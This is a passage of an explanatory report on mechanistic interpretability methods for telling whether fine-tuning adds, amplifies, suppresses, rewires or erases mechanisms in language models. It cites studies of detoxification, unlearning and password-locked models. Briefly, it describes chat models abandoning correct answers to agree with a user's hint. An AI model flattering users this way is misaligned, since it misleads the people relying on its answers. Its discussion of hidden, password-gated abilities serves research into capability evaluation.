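# Does fine-tuning add new behaviour or disable existing circuits? What mechanistic interpretability can test

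## The question and the terms it needs

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained neural network on a smaller, more specific dataset or reward. Developers of language models first train a network to predict text, mostly from the web, and then fine-tune it to follow instructions, decline certain requests or do better at mathematics. The base model is the model before the fine-tuning under study. Fine-tuning clearly changes a model's outputs, but its effect on the computations that produce them is much less clear. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of those computations, try to determine that effect.

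OpenAI trained GPT-2 medium, a small language model released in 2019, on web pages, and some prompts make it produce insults and obscenities. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned it on pairs of continuations, one clean and one toxic, to make it favour the clean ones. On 1,199 prompts that tend to draw extremely toxic text, its automated toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

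What happened inside the network? Perhaps training destroyed the weights that used to turn a hostile prompt into an insult. Perhaps those weights are all still there, and something earlier in the network no longer sets them off, or something later cancels what they produce. Or a competing habit, say of carrying on politely, grew strong enough to win. Any of these would lower the score. They differ in what can happen next: a mechanism that survives may come back through a clever prompt or a little more training, while a mechanism that is gone has to be learned again. (Lee and colleagues concluded that training had bypassed the capability and left it in place.)

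The same question arises when a model starts behaving in a new way. Many chat models abandon a correct answer when the user adds "I think the answer is B", and a common explanation is that training on human preferences taught them to agree with users. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, traced this behaviour in multiple-choice tests largely to a few components that the base models already had.

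### Behaviour, capability and five possible changes

Behaviour is what a model outputs on given inputs. A capability is a computation the network can perform, whether or not its outputs currently show it. *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) defines capability precisely. It splits an input into a part that identifies the task and a part that holds the data, x_d, and defines a capability as a function f of the data. A network has that capability on a set of inputs if, for every input in the set, a linear readout at some layer gives f(x_d). A linear readout is a weighted sum of the layer's activations, the numbers the network computes while it processes an input.

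The layer does not have to be the last one, so a network can have a capability that never reaches its output. A capability also depends on the set of inputs. For example, an 8-bit adder can add only numbers of up to 8 bits. Jain and colleagues call their definition idealised, and one gap in it is that a quantity can be readable at some layer even if no later part of the network uses it.

Fine-tuning can change the mechanism behind a capability, meaning the components and connections that carry it out, in five ways. The mechanism is *added* if the base model lacked it and fine-tuning built it. It is *amplified* if the base model had it and fine-tuning made it stronger or brought it into use more often. It is *suppressed* if it still exists after fine-tuning but no longer drives the output. It is *rewired* if fine-tuning connected existing components in a new way. It is *erased* if nobody can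 find it or switch it back on in the fine-tuned model.

The word "added" can mislead, because fine-tuning normally changes a transformer's weights without changing its number of layers or components. An added mechanism is therefore a new computation performed by existing components, so the distinction between adding and rewiring is not sharp.

"Erased" is a harder term still, because the evidence for it is a failed search, and researchers disagree about how far to search. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) counts knowledge as erased if no prompt, password or trigger can recover it without changing the weights. By that criterion, two well-known unlearning methods (training meant to remove particular knowledge) achieve erasure, even though light fine-tuning can bring some of the knowledge back. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) tests whether the information survives in intermediate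 layers and can be restored there, and concludes that most approximate unlearning methods only suppress it. Much of the apparent conflict comes from different definitions. This report uses the stricter one, under which knowledge that returns after light fine-tuning was probably never erased.

Jain and colleagues proposed three explanations for why an undesired capability disappears from a model's outputs after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may have added a minimal transformation, such as a negation, that alters the capability's result while the old computation still runs. It may have deleted the capability. Or it may have strengthened another capability that fits the same inputs and now supplies the answer. They use the term "wrapper" for a small, localised change that alters the output of an existing capability, and fine-tuning typically produced one in their synthetic models.

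In the terms above, deletion is erasure. The other two explanations each involve more than one change. A wrapper is a small added mechanism that suppresses a large old one, and displacement amplifies one mechanism while suppressing another.

Real training runs also mix these changes. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) found that training four models against toxic text turned down components that push towards toxicity and turned up others that push away from it. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied how Meta's Llama-7B keeps track of which object is in which box. They found 72 attention heads (components that move information between words) that do this. After fine-tuning on arithmetic, the same 72 heads still gave 88% to 89% of the improved accuracy, which looks like amplification. But the circuits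 they then found in the fine-tuned models had 175 heads and roughly contained the old one. The extra heads were already in the base model, so whether fine-tuning added a mechanism or rewired one depends on what those heads did before. The question of whether fine-tuning "adds or disables" therefore only makes sense for one mechanism at a time.

### The parts of a transformer

Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position a transformer keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. In GPT-2 medium it holds 1,024 numbers and passes through 24 layers. Each layer has two blocks, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Leaving out a rescaling step, one layer does this:

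x_mid = x + Attention(x)

x_new = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field's methods, stresses that the final vector is a sum of contributions that researchers can separate. Because the contributions are added, a late component can also cancel an early one by writing its opposite. The early computation then still runs in full but has no effect on the output.

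An attention head carries information from one position to another. It computes a "query" at the current position and a "key" at every position it can attend to, and the match between query and key sets how much attention each position receives. Two weight matrices, called value and output, determine what the head copies from those positions. Because separate weights control where a head attends and what it copies, training can change either one.

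The MLP works on each position by itself and consists of neurons, 4,096 per layer in GPT-2 medium. Neuron i has a key vector kᵢ, which determines when it fires, and a value vector vᵢ, which it adds to the stream when it does:

MLP(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … , with mᵢ = σ(kᵢ · x)

Here σ is a fixed nonlinear function that keeps a neuron's activation near zero when x points away from its key. (Attention heads also have keys and values, but those are different objects.) Suppose a neuron's value vector makes swear words more likely. Fine-tuning could change vᵢ so that the neuron no longer promotes them. It could change kᵢ so that the neuron fires on other inputs. Or it could leave both alone and change earlier layers so that x no longer matches the key, leaving the neuron intact but inactive.

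In this report, a feature usually means a direction in activation space that corresponds to a concept. The further the activations point along a "toxicity" direction, the more strongly that concept is present. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats this picture as a useful approximation with known exceptions. Networks seem to store more features than they have dimensions, so the directions overlap, and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

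A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that carries out a task. The standard small example is a circuit that continues a repeated sequence such as A B C A B. One attention head records at each position which token came just before it, so the position of C is marked "after B". At the second B, another head finds the position with that mark and predicts C. Outside toy models, circuits seldom explain behaviour this neatly. Barez and colleagues put the share of behaviour that a circuit typically explains at 60% to 80%.

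### Kinds of fine-tuning

In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example answers and learns to give each next token in them a higher probability. The learning rate, which scales each adjustment of the weights, is often one to three orders of magnitude lower than in the original training, according to Jain and colleagues.

Preference training uses pairs of answers, one better and one worse. The method that comes up most often below is direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimises

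−log σ( β [ log(π(y₊)/π₀(y₊)) − log(π(y₋)/π₀(y₋)) ] )

where y₊ and y₋ are the better and the worse answer, π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, σ here the logistic function and β a constant. The loss falls as the model comes to favour y₊ over y₋ more than the frozen copy does.

Reinforcement learning (RL) scores answers the model itself has written and makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score may come from a second model trained on human judgements or from a check, such as whether a sum is right. The training method may well affect whether earlier capabilities survive. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) cites studies in which RL preserved them better than supervised fine-tuning did under comparable settings.

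Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a way to carry out any of these that uses fewer computing resources. It freezes the original weight matrices and, for each one chosen, trains a pair of thin matrices and adds their product to it. This limits the form of the change, though not necessarily its effect. In the box-tracking study, the base model's circuit accounted for almost the same share of accuracy with LoRA (89%) as with full fine-tuning (88%).

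### Four operations on a network

*Probing* means training a simple classifier to read a piece of information from a model's activations. Lee and colleagues took 561,808 web comments that people had labelled toxic or non-toxic, fed them to GPT-2 medium, and trained a linear classifier on the last layer's residual stream. It classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. This shows that the information is in the activations, but not whether the model uses it. Barez and colleagues warn that a flexible enough probe may compute the information itself instead of reading it from the activations. A common safeguard is to train the same kind of probe on random labels and compare its accuracy with that of the probe trained on the real ones.

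*Ablation* means removing a component's contribution, usually by setting its output to zero or to its average over many inputs. Prakash and colleagues gave Llama-7B sentences about seven boxes, such as "The apple is in Box F", followed by "Box F contains the". They then replaced the output of every attention head outside the 72 they had identified with its average. Accuracy stayed at 66%, the same as for the whole model, while random sets of 72 heads scored about zero. This shows that the 72 heads suffice when the MLPs are left running. Removing the 72 heads instead would test whether the model needs them, but unchanged accuracy would prove little, since networks often have other components that can do the same job.

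*Activation patching* replaces some activations in one run of a model with those from another run or another model, to measure their effect on the output. Gupta and colleagues ran each question twice, with and without a hint towards a wrong answer. In the run with the hint, they replaced the outputs of eight attention heads at the last token with those from the run without the hint. In three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, this reversed 69% to 92% of the switches to the wrong answer, compared with at most 8% when they patched eight random heads.

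The second run can also come from a different model, which is most useful for comparing a model before and after training. Yang and colleagues, for example, set chosen neurons of a base model to the values they take after DPO and measured how far toxicity fell. The method assumes that the two models represent things similarly. This is reasonable when one model was made by lightly training the other, but becomes less so with longer training.

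*Steering* means adding a chosen vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Lee and colleagues subtracted a multiple of their probe's direction from the last layer of the untuned GPT-2 medium, without changing any weights. The toxicity score dropped from 0.453 to 0.245, nearly as far as it had with DPO. This is good evidence that the direction affects the output, but weak evidence about how DPO works, because two interventions can lower the same score through different mechanisms.

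### What each change predicts

Retraining is another test, and it doesn't require access to activations. For a lost behaviour, researchers train the fine-tuned model to show it again and count the steps or examples this takes. The count is informative only when compared with a control, ideally a model that never had the capability. For a gained behaviour, researchers can measure how little training the base model needs to show it. Gupta and colleagues got Llama-3.1-8B to follow hints in chat format by training it on about 200 generic assistant examples that contained no hints. A version fine-tuned on 939,000 examples followed hints no more often. The 200 examples on other subjects seem unlikely to have built such a mechanism from nothing.

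Slow relearning does not by itself prove that a mechanism is absent. *DETER* (2026) counted how many tokens of medical text different models needed to match a model that had trained on such text from the start. Models whose original training had actively suppressed medical learning needed substantially more tokens than models that had never seen the material, so training can evidently create an obstacle to learning.

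Probes cannot always distinguish a disabled mechanism from an erased one. If a wrapper cancels a mechanism's result after the network has computed it, a probe placed before the wrapper will still detect that result. But if training has cut off the mechanism's trigger, the mechanism never runs and there may be nothing to detect, just as after erasure. Faint signals also make probe results harder to interpret. In the small networks of *Hidden not Deleted* (2026), stronger probes still detected residual information about a feature after training had weakened it.

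Patching separates the cases better if we keep track of what is patched in. Copying the old mechanism's output from the base model into the fine-tuned one can restore the behaviour even if the mechanism is gone, because the patch supplies that output directly. Restoring only the mechanism's input, or ablating a suspected wrapper, is a better test of whether the mechanism survives, because the fine-tuned model's own weights then have to produce the output.

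The table sets out what each change predicts if it happens alone. An asterisk marks a prediction that at least one other change shares.

| Change | Probe | Patching | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added | Finds the result after fine-tuning but not in the base model* | The components behind the behaviour play no such role in the base model | The base model needs as much training as any model new to the task* |
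| Amplified | Finds the result in both models* | The same components carry the behaviour in both models*, with a larger effect after fine-tuning | The base model shows the behaviour after little training* |
| Suppressed | Finds the result in both models if the block comes after the mechanism*; may find nothing after fine-tuning if the block comes before it* | Copying in the old result restores the behaviour*; so does restoring the mechanism's input or ablating the wrapper | The old behaviour returns after little training* |
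| Rewired | Finds the separate parts in both models*, their new combination only after fine-tuning* | The same components carry the behaviour in both models*, but along different connections | No firm prediction; quick if few connections have to change* |
| Erased | Finds no more after fine-tuning than in a model that never had the capability* | Copying in the old result can restore the behaviour*; restoring the mechanism's input does not | The old behaviour takes as much training as in a model new to the task* |

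## What outputs and training curves can and cannot show

Most of what we know about a fine-tuned model comes from its outputs and training loss curves, which are much easier to get than a description of its circuits. A network small enough to work through by hand shows why outputs and loss curves can fail to reveal whether fine-tuning added new behaviour or disabled an existing circuit.

### Three networks with the same answers

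Take a network that counts the a's in a string. Each "a" adds a weight w to a running total, other letters add nothing, and a gain g multiplies the total at the end. For a string with n a's the output is

y = g · w · n

The base model has gain g = 1 and w = 1, so it answers 3 to "abaa". Fine-tuning can stop it from outputting the count in more than one way. It can set g to 0 and leave w at 1, giving network A, or set w to 0 and leave g at 1, giving network B. Both networks answer 0 to every string, so no set of test strings can distinguish them, however large. Distinguishing them requires access to their internals. If g is set to 1, A answers 3 to "abaa" again, but B still answers 0 because its gain was already 1 and it has no count to multiply.

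Many different settings of a model's weights compute the same function from inputs to outputs, so outputs alone cannot show which setting training produced. Philosophers of science call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits several theories equally well.

A and B are an extreme case, since two real models hardly ever agree on every input. Network C is more lifelike. Its counting weight is intact, and its gain stays at 0 unless the string contains a rare token, say "#", which sets the gain to 1. So C answers 0 to "abaa" and 3 to "abaa#". Outputs can distinguish C from the other two, but only on strings that few people would think to try. If one string in ten million contains "#", a tester who draws a million strings at random has a 90% chance of never meeting it. If the gate needs five particular tokens in a row, from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 3 × 10²³ sequences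 to try. (Researchers build language models like C on purpose, with a password as the trigger, so that they can check whether a search finds an ability they know is there.)

### When a lost behaviour comes back

If C answers 3 to "abaa#" even once, training did not erase its counter. Many answers of 0 show little, because A and B would give them too, and so would C on any string without the trigger. The same asymmetry holds for language models, provided the new prompt does not supply the ability. A correct answer proves nothing if the prompt contained it, and a prompt with many worked examples may itself teach the model the task.

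The classic example is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities when a network trains on something new. In 2023 Kotha and colleagues explained much of this loss in language models as a change in task inference. A prompt rarely states its task outright, so the model has to infer it. After fine-tuning, that inference leans towards the tasks in the new data, and the old skill can survive unused. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) cites this work as evidence that a different prompt can restore lost capabilities. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar view from experiments on synthetic data. It attributes many drops in performance to lost "task alignment" rather than lost knowledge, and traces the damage to the first steps of training on a new task.

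In the case Palit and colleagues studied, lost recall partly returned without any change to the prompt. They trained a transformer on two sets of invented biographies until it could recall every fact, then fine-tuned it only on new people, whose biographies overlapped with the second set but not the first. Recall of the first set collapsed well before the model had learned the new facts. It partly recovered as the model learned them, then slowly and permanently declined. Because fine-tuning never repeated an old fact, the recovery must have come from knowledge that survived the collapse.

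A simplified model of memory explains how this can happen. The stored facts share some structure, so updates that favour the new answers shift the internal representations of all the old facts in the same direction. The new answers then outrank the old ones, but the ranking among the old answers hardly changes. Once the network has learned the new facts individually, the shift interferes with them too, and training reverses it. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the shift from their transformer, the collapse disappeared. A tester who had measured recall only at its lowest point would have reported that the old facts were gone.

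Failed searches mislead in practice too. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) compares models that had undergone unlearning with a reference model that never learned the facts. Some matched the reference on the phrasings used in unlearning, but on held-out paraphrases of the same facts, their loss averaged 2.82 nats below the reference level (each nat is a factor of about 2.7 in probability). Among models produced by methods that train on a loss over the unwanted facts, 77% to 87% failed this wider check.

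Training curves have a related weakness, because a behaviour can stay at zero while the network continues to change. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained transformers on strings from an artificial grammar. In one version, the grammar had four levels, and each symbol could expand into any of six interchangeable pairs of lower-level symbols. They then fine-tuned the models on strings that used only three of the six pairs. The share of the three deleted pairs in the models' output soon fell from half to almost nothing at every level.

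The models could still process the deleted expansions, though. Given a context full of them, a model predicted a permitted ending about as well as the grammar allows, and swapping a permitted pair for a deleted one barely changed its internal state. This ability decayed only after orders of magnitude more training. The time until the behaviour disappeared was inversely proportional to the learning rate, while the time until the representation decayed was inversely proportional to the square of the learning rate. Luo and colleagues saw a similar gap in a model trained on two languages and fine-tuned on one. The time at which a behaviour disappears therefore doesn't show when the network lost what supported it, or whether it has.

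### Counting the bits that training adds

The amount of training needed to change a model's outputs may be more informative than the outputs themselves, because bringing out an existing ability should take less training than building a new one. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, January 2026) turns this intuition into a quantity measured in bits.

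If a model gives the correct label a probability p, its loss on that label is −log₂ p bits: 1 bit at p = ½, and 0 at p = 1. This is also how long a message must be to send the label to someone who holds the same model. Now fine-tune on n examples in sequence and record the loss on each one before the model trains on it. The sum is the cost of sending all the labels to a partner who updates an identical copy along the way. Part of that cost reflects unpredictability that no amount of training removed. To leave it out, subtract what the final model would still pay on n fresh examples:

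EDL = Σᵢ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n · L_test(θ*)

Here ℓ is the loss on example i under θᵢ₋₁, the weights just before training on that example, and L_test(θ*) is the final model's average loss on test data. The difference, called excess description length (EDL), is the information the model took from the training data and can use on new inputs. Random yes/no labels give a loss of 1 bit each, both before training and on new data afterwards, so their EDL is about zero.

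A simplified example shows how EDL should distinguish eliciting an old ability from teaching a new one. Suppose a base model is at chance on a yes/no task. If five examples are enough to elicit perfect performance, the EDL is 5 bits whether the dataset has 10 examples or 1,000, so the EDL per example falls from 0.5 bits to 0.005. If the model instead stays at chance for 2,000 examples and then masters the task, the EDL is still zero after 1,000 examples, because encoding their labels takes 1,000 bits and encoding 1,000 new labels would take just as many. After 3,000 examples the EDL is 2,000 bits, or 0.67 per example, and after 10,000 it falls to 0.2 per example.

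Donoway and colleagues treat EDL per example as the signature of elicitation if it only falls as the dataset grows, and as a signature of teaching if it rises at first. In the simplified case, the elicited model's curve also rises, between the fourth and fifth examples, but few people would measure datasets that small. The two curves have the same shape, with one stretched 400 times, so the signature depends heavily on scale.

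The experimental support is still fairly strong. Donoway and colleagues preview results on arithmetic and reasoning tasks in which the two patterns appear consistently across Llama, Qwen and TinyStories models. In the most telling experiment, they first taught the base model a skill, such as multiplication in operator notation. This changed a task from the teaching pattern to the eliciting pattern and cut the information needed by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. *Bits That Count* also reports that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance, often a few bits from a single example.

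Researchers can count trained parameters instead of bits. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the gap between a pre-trained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters, which is still a small number for models with billions.

EDL is an average over a distribution of inputs, so learning a rule that saves Δ bits on a fraction π of them adds only about π·Δ bits per example. If an ability appears only when "#" does, as in network C, learning it would hardly change the EDL measured on ordinary strings. EDL also includes information about format. A model that has to write "The answer is 7" where it used to write "7" absorbs information about the wording before any about the sums, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the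 answer tokens. EDL also depends on the training algorithm, so comparisons must use the same one.

### The shortest program that does the task

In 2023 Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis: a language model learns nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pre-training, and later training teaches it which formats to use with people. Supporters pointed out that 1,000 examples can turn a pre-trained model into a good instruction-follower, that updating under 1% of the parameters is often enough, and that a careful prompt sometimes works without any training. Critics answered that performance on many tasks keeps improving as the number of training examples grows well beyond a handful. Both sides can be right, because the hypothesis includes no definition of "knowledge" and no required level of performance.

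Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, restated it in February 2026 in terms of program length. The complexity of a task T at performance δ, given a model with weights θ, is

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length of P : P scores at least δ on T, with access to θ }

where P ranges over programs. The hypothesis then becomes a claim that for many tasks which no short program can do alone, a short program exists once it can call on a pre-trained model.

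Nobody can compute this minimum, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues looked for short programs and measured their lengths. Each program is a Python script that adapts the model and then answers the test questions. Any prompts, training examples or adapter weights inside the script count towards its length, but the model's weights and the standard software libraries do not. The shortest useful programs contained compressed prompts. Longer ones contained compressed training examples and fine-tuned the model on them when run, and the longest contained LoRA weights.

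The programs can be very short. Without adaptation, three pre-trained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of a set of grade-school mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the largest model, Olmo3 32B, to 72.2%. A program of about 150 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%, and much longer programs added little. For English-to-French translation, a 3,992-bit program raised Olmo3 7B's score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with reference translations.

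Vergara-Browne and colleagues needed far longer programs to get the best performance they could from models that had only been pre-trained than to get strong performance from post-trained ones. The pre-trained Olmo3 7B needed about 0.6 megabytes for the mathematics problems and 3 megabytes for instruction following. For the pre-trained SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, mathematics performance kept improving until the program reached 6.2 gigabytes. After the developers' own post-training (the fine-tuning that follows pre-training), both models reached strong performance with about a kilobyte, and longer programs made little difference.

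This drop from gigabytes to a kilobyte could occur even if post-training had taught the model the task, since the information would then be in the weights. It therefore doesn't prove that post-training only surfaces what was already there. Vergara-Browne and colleagues note that the post-training data of both models included the training sets of both benchmarks, and they ran two further tasks to separate out this effect. Every length they report is also an upper bound, so a half-kilobyte program shows that half a kilobyte is enough, but a program shorter than the 6.2-gigabyte one could still exist.

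Program length also leaves out computing time. A few hundred bytes of Python can generate unlimited multiplication problems and train a network on them for a month. If the network ends up with a multiplication circuit, that circuit is new even though the program was short. The definition partly avoids this problem because it applies only to tasks that are complex without a model, which excludes multiplication. But Vergara-Browne and colleagues have no practical way to measure this complexity for the tasks they are interested in.

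### Reweighting what the model could already write

A third approach compares the outputs a model could produce before training with those it produces afterwards. In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (May 2026), Li and Liu argue that what matters is whether training makes outputs the model could already produce more likely or enables new ones. They reject the usual contrast, in which supervised fine-tuning imitates and reinforcement learning discovers. They call their account a free-energy perspective because the objective has the same form as free energy in physics, with reward in place of negative energy.

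Much reinforcement learning on language models maximises a reward while penalising departures from the starting model. For a single prompt, write π₀(y) for the probability that the starting model gives to output y, q(y) for the probability after training, and R(y) for the reward. The objective is

J(q) = Σ q(y) R(y) − β · KL(q ‖ π₀), with KL(q ‖ π₀) = Σ q(y) log( q(y)/π₀(y) )

The KL term is zero when q equals π₀ and grows as they diverge, and β sets how much that divergence costs. To find the best q, define a candidate

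q*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives R(y) = β log(q*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. Put this into J, and the π₀ terms cancel:

J(q) = β log Z − β · KL(q ‖ q*)

The first term does not depend on q, and a KL term is never negative. So J is largest exactly when q = q*. (Li and Liu get the same result with a Lagrange multiplier.)

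The solution multiplies each output's old probability by a factor that depends only on its reward, and then rescales. An output with probability zero therefore stays at zero whatever its reward. In that sense the optimum only reweights outputs that already had some probability, but this can still transform what users see. Suppose a correct answer has a starting probability of 1 in 1,000 and a reward of 1, and everything else has a reward of 0. At β = 1, training to the optimum raises the correct answer's probability to about 0.3%. At β = 0.1, the factor is e¹⁰, about 22,000, and the model gives the correct answer 96% of the time, which would look like a new ability on a leaderboard.

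A language model assigns every possible output a probability above zero. The softmax function turns each token's score z into a probability, exp(z) divided by the sum of exp(z) over the whole vocabulary, which is always positive. The probability of a string is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is positive too. The model therefore puts some probability on a correct proof of any theorem, as long as the proof fits in its context window. If "within reach" meant "has non-zero probability", training could never bring anything new within reach.

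Any final distribution q can be described as a reweighting of the starting distribution π₀ if we choose R(y) = β log(q(y)/π₀(y)). Li and Liu use this to bring supervised fine-tuning into their account. The same construction works for a randomly initialised network, because it also gives every string a positive probability. By that reasoning pre-training "only reweights" too, so the phrase doesn't distinguish fine-tuning from pre-training.

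Li and Liu therefore replace non-zero probability with *accessible support*, the set of behaviours that a model can practically produce within a finite budget for sampling, search and training. This definition needs a threshold. If a behaviour has probability p per attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in N independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. For 1,000 attempts, the chance is 63% if p is one in a thousand and 0.1% if p is one in a million. Here p must be the total probability of all outputs that count as the behaviour. Any particular 500-token solution is extremely improbable, even for a model that almost always solves the problem, because the model could word the solution in many other ways.

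The threshold matters for training as well as for testing. At β = 0.03, the formula for q* would raise an answer's probability from 10⁻¹² to above 99%. But a training run that samples a million answers has only a one-in-a-million chance of ever producing that answer, so it will almost certainly never reward the answer or reach this optimum.

Li and Liu sort behaviours by how hard they are to reach by ordinary sampling. The model already produces some reliably and others only rarely, after many attempts. Repeated-sampling tests of reasoning models look for correct answers among these rare outputs. Other behaviours lie behind what Li and Liu call barriers, where the model would have to complete a long run of unlikely intermediate steps, and reaching them takes search, tools or feedback on partial work. The last category is outputs with zero starting probability. A softmax model never assigns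 a probability of exactly zero, so this category is best treated as a limiting case. Li and Liu set no numerical threshold, and say that the boundary depends on the base model, the sampling method, the evaluation and the computing budget. That is reasonable, but two laboratories with different budgets can then disagree about whether the same training run created a capability.

### A suppressed circuit or a cheap new one

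Networks A and B show that none of these measures can reliably distinguish a circuit that training switched back on from a new one that was easy to learn. Suppose both networks are trained to count again, on the same strings and with the same learning rate. The output g · w · n is symmetric in g and w. A starts with g = 0 and w = 1, and B starts with g = 1 and w = 0, so each step changes A's gain exactly as it changes B's weight, and A's weight exactly as it changes B's gain. The two networks therefore have identical outputs at every step and identical loss curves, even though A is reopening a gate in front of a working counter and B is rebuilding the counter.

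EDL depends only on the losses along that curve, so it is the same in both cases. The shortest repair programs, "set g to 1" and "set w to 1", are equally long. The free-energy account starts from the output distribution, which was identical before training, so it also gives the same result for both.

B may be too easy a case, since its whole counter is one weight. In a language model, the counter might take thousands of weights, and rebuilding them would require far more learning than reopening a gate. That difference is why these measures work as well as they do in the multiplication experiment, but there they are measuring how much the network had to learn. A low value is evidence against a large new mechanism, but it doesn't rule out a small one that training assembled quickly from parts the base model already had. Donoway and colleagues describe EDL as agnostic about mechanism and write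 that models with similar values may differ a great deal inside.

Accessible support can also misclassify cases. Network A never answers 3 to "abaa", however often it is sampled, so by Li and Liu's criterion reopening its gate would count as creating a capability, although the counter was there throughout. Conversely, a model that guesses blindly on four-option questions picks the right letter a quarter of the time, so correct answers are well within its accessible support even though nothing in the model computes them.

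Measuring how much training a model needs to regain a capability is much more informative with the right control. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) compares two models that lacked the same knowledge. One had learned it and then gone through an unlearning method called RMU, and the other had trained on data with that material filtered out. When fine-tuned on the missing material, the unlearned model caught up with an unfiltered baseline within 50 steps, while the filtered model needed 350. If both had needed 50, the fast recovery would have shown only that the material is easy to learn. "Reverse fine-tuning" tests on small models with known circuits rely on a similar comparison.

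Even with a control, relearning speed can wrongly suggest that a rule is gone. Suppose a model relearned a seemingly deleted grammar rule more slowly than a new model learns it from scratch. The first model could still hold the rule, and whatever fine-tuning put in its place could be slowing the relearning, like the obstacle that training created in the medical-text models of *DETER*.

One way around this problem is to retrain the model on data that cannot teach the missing ability. If the ability returns anyway, quick relearning is no longer a plausible explanation. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) describes this result in models that identify logical clauses. After one clause was erased, fine-tuning on unrelated clauses could bring it back. Nearly all of the measured change in the weights ran back along the line of the erasure, as it would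 if the erasure had moved the weights only a short distance from values that still worked.

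## Small models whose circuits are known in advance

Researchers can work out what fine-tuning did to a circuit much more easily if they already know the circuit, but nobody fully knows the circuits of a large language model. Some researchers therefore fine-tune networks small or artificial enough that they know beforehand what the base model computes, then look for what remains. Much of the later debate goes back to the 2023 experiments of Jain and colleagues, who concluded that fine-tuning rarely alters a pre-trained capability and usually adds a wrapper over it. Their appendices also contain cases where fine-tuning did much more than add a wrapper.

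### A counter written into the weights

Jain and colleagues obtained their base models in two ways. One was to use Tracr, a library that compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, so the network runs the program without any training. Their main program counts the a's in a string by marking each token as "a" or not, selecting the marked positions and outputting how many there are. The compiled network has three blocks, each with one attention head and an MLP. An attention map, a grid of how much attention each position pays to every other, shows the counter because only the a's receive attention.

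The team also built a model by ordinary training, because compiled weights are mostly zeros and so don't closely resemble those of a trained network. This transformer had about 3 million parameters and was trained on strings from a probabilistic context-free grammar, a set of rules that replace symbols with other symbols at random until only letters remain, here a, b and c. Each training example starts with a token for the task and a token for the letter, followed by the string and the correct answer. For instance, if the tokens are "count" and "a", the answer is the number of a's among the last 40 letters. The model learned five families of tasks, including one about where in the string a letter occurs for the sixth time. The researchers knew which skills the training had covered and how often, but not the model's exact circuits.

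Fine-tuning then taught each network to count b's.

### The planted shortcut

Whether an old skill survives fine-tuning may depend on how useful it is for the new task. Jain and colleagues define this usefulness precisely. They count f as a capability if a linear readout at some layer gives its result. Suppose fine-tuning can turn f into g∘f (g applied to the result of f), and g∘f gives the right answer on every fine-tuning example. Then f is *strongly relevant* to the new task if g∘f is also right on all other inputs from the distribution those examples came from, and *weakly relevant* if it is not. In their example, the task is to continue a film review in the same spirit. Recognising the reviewer's sentiment is strongly relevant, but spotting negative words is only weakly relevant because it fails when a reviewer writes that a film was "not bad".

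The team produced weak relevance by planting a spurious correlation. In a chosen share of the fine-tuning strings, the number of b's was exactly one more than the number of a's, so a network could get these strings right by counting a's as before and adding 1. They produced strong relevance by including counting b's in pre-training. This made up 30% of the counting tasks for one model and 0.1% for another. Before fine-tuning, the first model counted b's correctly 99.9% of the time and the second 27.1%. Both counted a's almost perfectly.

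The table gives accuracy after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. "Ordinary strings" are strings without the planted correlation.

| Counting tasks on b in pre-training | Fine-tuning strings with the correlation | Counts a's, ordinary strings | Counts b's, ordinary strings | Counts b's, correlated strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | None | 10.2% | 99.8% | 79.7% |
| 0.1% | All | 17.5% | 0% | 100% |
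| 30% | None | 97.5% | 100% | 95.4% |
| 30% | All | 41.2% | 19.6% | 100% |

The second row fits a network that counts a's and adds 1, which would always be right with the shortcut and never right without it. The last row is more surprising because that model could already count b's and still switched to the shortcut. The switch required a perfect correlation. When 20% of the fine-tuning strings lacked the shortcut, the same model still counted b's correctly on ordinary strings.

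### Looking for the old counter

In three of the four rows, the network has largely stopped counting a's correctly. Jain and colleagues used four tests to check whether the counter was still present in the network.

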